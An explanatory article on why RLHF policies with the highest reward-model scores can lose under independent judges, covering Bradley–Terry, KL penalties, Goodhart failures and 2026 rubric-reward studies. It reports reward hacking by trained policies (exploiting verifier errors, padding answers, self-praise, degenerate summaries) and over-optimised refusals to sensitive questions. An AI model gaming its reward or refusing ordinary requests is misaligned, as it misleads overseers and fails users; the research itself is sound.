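# Why a model with the highest reward-model score can lose under an independent judge

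## What are the reward model, the reference model and the judge?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model so that people like its answers better. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in people's place. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. This works up to a point. Developers can save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. A later checkpoint can have a higher average reward-model score than an earlier one, yet lose when an independent judge compares their answers to the same prompts without seeing the scores.

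*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar case in a legal-reasoning model. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward, meaning the score that training maximises, rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while the number of correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. A test that small could mislead, but a larger test of 320 questions gave a similar result. The fully trained model failed 141 questions that the untrained model had got right, and got right only 4 that the untrained model had failed. Its answers had also grown by 86 words and contained more citations and more legal jargon. Accuracy could take the place of a judge here because the questions had right answers. Developers need reward models because most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key.

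### From comparisons to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic pipeline in three steps. Developers first take a model that can only continue text and teach it to answer instructions, using roughly 10,000 examples. Next they collect pairs of answers to around 100,000 prompts, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train the reward model on those choices. Finally, they train the instruction-tuned model to score higher with the reward model on a further set of prompts.

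The policy is the language model that changes in the last step. The term comes from reinforcement learning and here refers to the model as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the instruction-tuned model as it stood before the last step. Developers use it to measure how far the policy has drifted.

Training pipelines in 2026 are longer. Lambert describes many rounds of training, large stages of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and in some cases a final stage that merges several specialist models into one. Learned reward models still matter for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and helpfulness.

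An early example of preference data comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to read a Reddit post and two summaries of it and pick the better summary. The researchers released 64,832 of these comparisons. Their reward model started as a copy of a model that already wrote summaries, with one extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number.

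People supplied choices, though, and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for the response the person chose. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, the next update pushes the two scores towards each other.

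As Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy*, the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that two preferences determine a third. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the formula fixes the probability that they prefer A to C at about 0.778. (The odds of 1.5 and 2.33 multiply to 3.5, which is a probability of 0.778.) People may choose quite differently between A and C, and a single score per response cannot then reproduce all three preferences.

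Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a single score therefore has no meaning as a probability and is not a measure of confidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves every training comparison unchanged, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 4 for a piece of code and 2 for a poem therefore does not show that the code is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a similar example to argue that if the data never compare poems with code, nothing in them supports a comparison between the two.

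In theory, the size of a point is less arbitrary than the position of zero. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry amounts to assuming noise of a fixed spread in people's choices. Under this assumption, a one-point gap means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. In practice, two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still spread their scores differently, because one is more confident than its accuracy warrants.

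Plotting several reward models on one chart requires correcting for differences in offset and scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each model's scores so that the policy before optimisation averaged zero, and rescaled them until the implied probabilities matched a validation set. Without such steps, a 5 from one reward model and a 3 from another cannot be ranked. When the same reward model scores two checkpoints on the same prompts, the constants cancel, so the gap between their averages reflects a real difference under that reward model.

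### Two ways to raise the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model gives each complete response one score. An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy writes the next batch of responses. After enough of these small updates, the policy may regularly write things that the reference model would almost never have written.

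In best-of-n, the developer draws n responses from the model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees only the first. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. Best-of-n can only choose among responses that the unmodified model produces, but n can be large. Gao and colleagues used values up to 60,000 in one experiment.

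Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Quality can still rise and then fall with this approach, according to the literature review in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

### Measuring drift and charging for it

The standard measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) for the reference model's probability. Then

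KL(π ‖ π₀) = the sum, over all responses y, of π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses drawn from the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, suppose the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The three terms of the KL divergence are 0.2 × log 0.4 = −0.18, 0.2 × log 0.5 = −0.14 and 0.6 × log 6 = 1.08, which add up to 0.75 nats. C contributes the only positive term, because the reference model rarely gave it and the policy now gives it most of the time. Swapping the two models in the formula yields 0.56, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although many papers call it one.

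Language models have too many possible responses to list, so developers sample responses from the policy, compute the log-ratio for each and take the average. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

Most RLHF training subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. The policy then maximises

expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

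where λ sets the price of drift (many papers write β for it). Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress the first. Without a penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and this would be so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

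With the penalty, the problem has an exact solution:

optimal π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response starts from its reference probability and gains or loses according to its score. The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a version of it. Substituting the solution into the objective turns it into λ · log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence between the policy and the solution. The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is smallest, at zero, when the policy equals the solution.

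The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work on control theory in the 2000s, and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

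The same three responses show what λ does. Let the reward model score A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| λ = 0.25 | <0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

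As λ falls, the average score and the divergence both rise, but each further gain in score adds more nats of divergence than the one before. At λ = 0.5, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds relative to other responses by exp(2), about 7.4. The factor is the same whether the point reflects a better answer or a mistake by the reward model. A real training run only approximates this solution, so a disappointing policy can come from a bad reward, an optimiser that has not reached the solution, or both.

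### Judges, win rates and over-optimisation

A judge is any evaluator that the policy was not optimised against. This depends on the evaluator's role, so a language model that grades finished checkpoints is a judge, but it becomes a source of proxy reward once its grades are used in training.

Human raters are the obvious choice of judge, since the reward model is supposed to predict their preferences, but they are expensive and they disagree. In the summarisation study, the hired raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a subset of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

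Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a larger reward model as the ground truth. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and test proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise against a proxy and measure the gold model's score as often as they liked, which let them fit curves to the decline in that score. However, the gold model is itself only an approximation of human raters.

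Many researchers now use a language model as the judge. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), GPT-4o scored the answers of 16 checkpoints of one model on 76 fixed tasks for signs that the model sought power or self-preservation as a means to other goals. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from a different company, scored the same answers as a check. A panel pools the verdicts of several models. Model judges have biases, and *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns that a judge that looks accurate overall can still choose badly among several answers to one prompt.

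Judges report their verdicts as average scores or win rates. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, collected 7-point ratings for accuracy, coverage and coherence. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's response to another's, with ties counted as half. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the only measures of a model consistent with both the preferences in comparison data and how often the model produces each response are forms of win rate. Average reward carries the same information only if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds.

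The average score and the win rate can favor different checkpoints. Suppose that on ten prompts the later checkpoint beats the earlier one by 5 points three times and loses by 1 point seven times. Its average is 0.8 points higher, but its win rate is 30%. A judge that always chose the response with the higher reward-model score would prefer the earlier checkpoint on seven of the ten prompts. Part of a disagreement between the average score and a judge's win rate may therefore come from how the two are calculated, even if the reward model makes no errors.

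A win rate also depends on the opponent. Stiennon and colleagues compared their models' summaries with summaries written by people. A model trained on human feedback won 61% of the time, and a model ten times its size without such training won 43%. These figures don't show how often the first model would beat the second.

Over-optimisation is the stage at which the gold score falls as proxy reward rises. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy can earn high proxy reward even on prompts it has never seen. The problem is what the proxy measures. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

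Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties, which allowed heavier optimisation against the reward model. Raters found that light optimisation improved the summaries but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

An imperfect reward model may or may not lead to this outcome, depending on whether its errors favour the responses that optimisation makes more common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example of one that does not, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy ranks all responses correctly, and best-of-n with it never does systematic harm, however large n becomes.

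## Do the highest-scoring models really lose?

When a judge rates a policy less favorably than the reward model does, the policy may have improved by less than its score indicated (a shortfall), stopped improving while the score kept rising (a plateau), or become worse than an earlier version of itself (a loss). After a shortfall, the latest checkpoint is still the best one. After a plateau, further training wastes money. Only a loss gives a developer a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint. Researchers have observed all three, and "reward hacking" can refer to any of them.

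### What human judges found

When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty too far, summary quality declined and the policies lost under human judges. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written themselves. They chose the policy's summaries less and less often, even as an early version of the reward model predicted further improvement.

A penalty weight of 0.10 produced a KL divergence of 3.8 nats, 0.07 produced 9.4 and 0.05 produced 19. The paper's appendix shows summaries from a heavily over-optimised policy that had reached 250 nats. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The other summaries follow the same template. A landlord, a roommate or an employee "stubbornly" does something, often despite a "reasonable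 compromise offer". This is followed by three question marks, the words "negatively effecting", some swearing and usually a plea such as "pls halp". The summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

Another test from the same project may help explain where the pleas came from. The researchers took good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the version with the added question about two times in three, while one with 6.7 billion parameters preferred it only about one time in four.

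Labellers compared each policy with the posters' summaries, so the fall in quality was measured by win rates against a common opponent. Such win rates can mislead, but with samples like these it is hard to imagine a direct comparison going the other way. A more serious limit is that the researchers had to optimise much further to get this result than they did for the policy they settled on. That 6.7-billion-parameter policy had drifted only 14 nats, and labellers preferred its summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length.

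The reward model was not unusually fragile either. Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n with ROUGE as the proxy reward, for n up to 2,048. ROUGE is an older automatic measure that counts the wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level.

At ordinary levels of optimisation, the evidence that reward models fail is less clear. The larger reward model agreed with labellers 70% of the time on pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and 62% of the time on pairs from the same model afterwards. But labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to 60%, probably because the summaries had become harder to tell apart.

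In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked for over-optimisation in chat assistants at Anthropic. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One supplied the reward during training, and the other only scored the results. Their scores stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the held-out one did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

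The method may understate this shortfall. Two models trained on halves of one dataset can make the same mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake will score well with both. Bai and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as inconclusive and consider human comparisons of snapshots from the training run the more rigorous test.

The researchers also had crowdworkers hold conversations in which two training snapshots of the model each proposed a reply at every turn. The crowdworkers chose the reply they preferred, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A one-point difference in reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The model improved considerably during training, but much less than its reward-model scores predicted.

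Bai and colleagues then tried to work out where the missing improvement had gone. They considered three explanations:

- The reward model had scored single replies added to existing conversations, whereas crowdworkers judged conversations that the snapshots had helped to write from the start.
- Score differences may not add up across several snapshots, since people's choices need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula.
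- The reward model may simply have overrated what the policy had learned to write.

To separate these, they first had the reward model score the crowdworkers' actual conversations. This alone removed a significant part of the discrepancy. Next they recalculated the Elo scores using only which reply in each pair the reward model scored higher, which made little difference. The remaining gap was between the reward model's rankings and the crowdworkers' choices on the same conversations, and only this part is evidence that the reward model was wrong about the policy. A developer who compares a training curve with a human evaluation on other prompts will therefore tend to see more over-optimisation than there is.

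The same project also produced a result closer to a loss, though without a measured win rate. At an earlier stage, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. A refusal scores well on harmlessness and is easy to learn, and Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness.

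### Rewards from a checklist

Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns a different kind of proxy reward. For each prompt, the developer has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A medical rubric might include "Lists at least three symptoms of X" or a criterion that the response advise seeing a doctor. A language model, called the verifier, decides whether the policy's response meets each criterion. The reward is the combined weight of the criteria it credits, divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the verifier credits the first two, the reward is 0.8.

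Unlike the score from a trained reward model, a rubric reward needs no human comparisons, has a fixed range from 0 to 1, and comes with a verdict on every criterion. Researchers can see exactly which credits a policy did not deserve. They can also distinguish cases where the verifier credits a criterion that the response does not meet from cases where the rubric leaves out something that matters.

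For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and scientific questions. They trained it twice in each field, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) scoring its responses against rubrics and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The training algorithm, GRPO, drew 16 responses to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the model's responses against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both.

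Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit from the verifier since the last check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

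These figures are conservative in one way, because one dissenting panel judge is enough to keep a criterion out of the numerator. But the rate is a ratio, so it can rise because the policy gains more undeserved credits or because it gains fewer deserved ones. A policy that has stopped improving will still gain some new credits through random variation in its responses and the verifier's mistakes, and most of these may be undeserved. A rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the policy's total reward is false.

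Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, and the mistakes were ordinary. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the response implied but didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same for both and barely changed during training.

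To measure how much this hurt the medical policies, Mahmoud and colleagues also tested them on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers.

| Training step | Panel's reward, weak verifier | HealthBench, weak verifier | HealthBench, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
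| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

By the panel's scores, the weak-verifier run mostly plateaus, with a small loss on HealthBench. There, the score peaks at step 200 and then loses about a fifth of its gain (a quarter according to the paper's text, but 19% according to its table). The final policy still scores well above the untrained model, so a developer who used it instead of the peak checkpoint would have lost only a little performance. Each configuration had only one training run, and a second might have peaked at a different step. The 32-billion-parameter policy did not decline by the panel's measure, since its best checkpoint was its last, at step 400.

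Larger losses appear in a later study, also from Scale AI and with the same cheap verifier. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained newer Qwen3 models for 600 steps. Every 20 steps, both the training verifier and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on questions from outside the training set. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% with the stronger judge around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training verifier climbed to 72%. In science, it fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. Smaller policies declined as well:

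| Policy size | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

Comparing the best of 30 noisy evaluations with a later average exaggerates any decline, so part of the 3-point drop in medicine may not be real. The drop of 16 to 22 points in science is too large to explain this way. It is also the most direct evidence that a later checkpoint can lose to an earlier one, because the judge, the questions and the training run are the same.

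Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in the stronger judge would move its whole curve up or down by the same amount, so it could not make the curve turn downwards while the training verifier's curve rises. A bias that grows as the policy's style changes could, and the two curves alone cannot rule this out. The researchers therefore also examined the responses, and found that late in training the policy had collapsed into repetitive, template-like answers.

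Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the uncertainty by adding the flaw themselves. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an ordinary rubric reward plus a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature. Depending on the run, the feature was a set of words, a particular format, a blessing or praise of the response itself. They used the rubric reward without the bonus to measure quality. In six of eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the reward without the bonus fell or levelled off. In the other two, the policy never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it almost never produced the feature by chance, which left training with almost nothing to reinforce.

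The results of the medical runs depended on the flaw. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without any bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Some judges would have missed such damage. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy on general instructions, again with a bonus for self-praise, its score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the same policy scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the untrained model.

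### When the verifier is right and the policy still loses

Developers might conclude from all this that they need a better verifier. On HealthBench, the strong verifier did avoid most of the decline. (A higher score on a fixed test does not guarantee a better training signal, however. In the writing experiments of *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), models that reasoned before scoring did better on such tests but usually worse as a source of reward.)

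Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three panel models compare the strong-verifier medical policy's final checkpoint with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel picked the trained checkpoint on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but picked the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without one. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. The winners differed on 312 of these, and in 304 of those cases the trained checkpoint won with the rubric and lost without it.

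The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Final checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This loss is more serious than a decline from a mid-run peak because the opponent is the model that training started from, so by this measure the whole run made the policy worse. Training with the weak verifier was even more harmful, with an overall decline of 2.26 points in medicine. The best of the four runs, in science with the strong verifier, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model.

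The rubrics are a plausible explanation. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria that penalise errors or other unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of criteria about inclusion that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its performance on criteria about avoidance slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose along with the total. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because they did not test whether training a policy on rebalanced rubrics would fix the problem.

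The size of the loss also depends on what the rubric-free judges were told to look for. They were asked to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. One of their five specific ratings was for conciseness. Such judges will penalize a policy that has nearly tripled the length of its answers, while a patient who wanted every possibility covered might be more forgiving. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste, but language models judged that too. The researchers compared the panel with medical and scientific experts and found that it agreed with them about as well as experts typically agree with one another. However, that comparison covered verdicts on individual criteria, not overall preferences between two answers.

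The disagreement is smaller on HealthBench prompts. The same policy's rubric score rose by almost half, from 0.212 to 0.308, which would look like a clear success on its own, but its overall rating from rubric-free judges slipped from 4.64 to 4.41. These judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts where both methods produced a winner. The trained policy's answers had lengthened by only two-thirds on HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors.

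### Finding the peak without a judge

Asking three frontier models to grade every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. It measures how far the policy has learned to write without the rubric as it would with the rubric in front of it.

To calculate the gap at a checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and draw ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in view, and how probable it finds the same response with only the user's prompt. The gap is

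average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. If a response averages −0.8 per token without the rubric and −0.5 with it, its gap is −0.3. The average gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the two ways of writing converge. Apart from its sign and the division by length, it estimates the KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

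The method works only if the responses written with the rubric in view stay good during training. The researchers checked this in the two weak-verifier runs and found that they did. The panel scored the medical responses between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the policy's best score without it.

Across the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It came closest to zero within 100 steps of the checkpoint that the panel scored highest. The weak verifier's own reward kept rising until the end or very near it, so it could not show when to stop. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, across three model sizes, choosing a checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's reward, while choosing by the verifier's reward lost between 0.45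 and 1.81 points.

The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning to satisfy its rubrics, but not that the rubrics are incomplete. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training. A developer who relied on the gap would have kept a checkpoint from around the time rubric-free judges rated the policy a full point below its starting model.

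## Why does a high score select for the reward model's errors?

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the highest-scoring response out of many usually benefits from both. This happens even if the reward model overrates responses no more often than it underrates them. Auctions work the same way, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

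### Random error makes gains smaller

Suppose a response's score is its true quality, X, plus an error, Z, that is unrelated to the quality. Both follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues show that a response with score s then has

expected quality = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads around its average. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. Symmetry gives the same answer. X and Z add up to 3, and neither is more likely than the other to be the larger part.

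If both variances are 1, best-of-n gives these averages:

| n | Score of the chosen response | Its true quality | Quality with an error-free reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A developer who took the scores at face value would expect twice the improvement that users get. Halving every score would correct that expectation, but best-of-n would still pick the same responses. Quality also keeps rising with n, so random error of this kind can explain why the improvement is smaller than the scores predict, but not why the model with the highest score loses under an independent judge.

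In an individual comparison, the lower-scoring response can still be better. If one response scores 3 and another scores 2, the second is better about 31% of the time. So a judge who sometimes prefers the lower-scoring response has not necessarily found over-optimisation.

The result depends on the assumptions. It can fail, for example, if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous mistakes are more common than under a bell curve. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores rise and then fall, and concluded that either the errors did not follow the assumed pattern or something else was also going wrong.

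### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Charles Goodhart's original 1975 remark about monetary policy was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. Scott Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* separates four ways this can happen and illustrates them with basketball. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines them more carefully.

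| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | The best player is 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse |
| Extremal | The proxy and the goal come apart at extreme values | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does not raise the goal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
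| Adversarial | Someone with other aims manipulates the proxy | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

The random error described above is regressional. Garrabrant calls this type the most benign and the hardest to avoid, and notes that if it is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice. A developer can measure how good that option is with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first proxy's errors. Anthropic's researchers tried to do this by training two reward models on separate halves of their data.

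### Errors that grow where data are scarce

A small change to the Gaussian example produces a loss. Suppose 95% of responses resemble the reward model's training data, and the error in their scores has a variance of 0.25. The other 5% are unlike anything in that data, and their error variance is 9. Quality has the same distribution in both groups, and the errors still average zero.

| Score | Share of responses with this score that are unfamiliar | Expected quality |
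|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 7% | 1.50 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.76 |
| 4 | 83% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.53 |

A familiar response almost never scores 5, because its quality would have to be exceptional. An unfamiliar one can get there through error alone. Above a score of about 3, looking for higher scores therefore mostly means looking for responses that the reward model cannot assess. (Beyond 5, expected quality creeps up again, by about a tenth of a point for each point of score.)

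A reward model can make large errors on responses that appear in few comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an extreme example with three responses, the first worth 1 and the others worth 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the first and second responses but only one between the first and third. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, there is a 27% chance that the labeller prefers the third response in that comparison. If this happens, the reward model can always reduce its training loss by raising the third response's score further, because no other comparison includes that response. A policy optimised against this reward model then learns to give the third response, which is worth 0.

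Real reward models do not store a separate score for each response, and developers often train them for only one pass through the data. The single pass helps. Zhu and colleagues show that after one update from equal scores, the gap between two responses' scores depends on each one's wins minus its losses, so a single comparison cannot raise a response's score by much.

More comparisons would fix this problem, but another remains even with unlimited data. A reward model usually learns from the starting policy's responses, then has to score responses from a policy that keeps changing. This change in the responses is called distribution shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that if the reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, training finds the best compromise for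 the starting policy's responses, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses.

The researchers illustrated this with a toy task in which each "response" was a point on a square and the true reward had many peaks and valleys. The reward model, a neural network with four hidden units, accurately ranked pairs of points where the starting policy put them. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward improved and then worsened. The researchers retrained the reward model on the same comparisons, giving more weight to points that the current policy was likely to produce. After three rounds, the policy was close to the best possible. They added no new labels, so the original data already contained the necessary information, but the reward model had been too small to use all of it at once.

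Ackermann and colleagues' evidence from language models is harder to interpret. On the Reddit summarisation task, their method raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as measured by a gold reward model. But the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and in a separate set of runs, that change alone produced about 8 of the 12 points gained. They also flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001. A pair of responses that had become a million times more probable would then count only about 1.4% more, so reweighting can have little effect.

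Both problems are extremal in Garrabrant's sense. Manheim and Garrabrant call them model insufficiency, meaning that the proxy is roughly right where people observed it but too crude or too poorly informed to be right elsewhere. They distinguish this from a change of regime, where the proxy is correct in the observed region but the world works differently outside it. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

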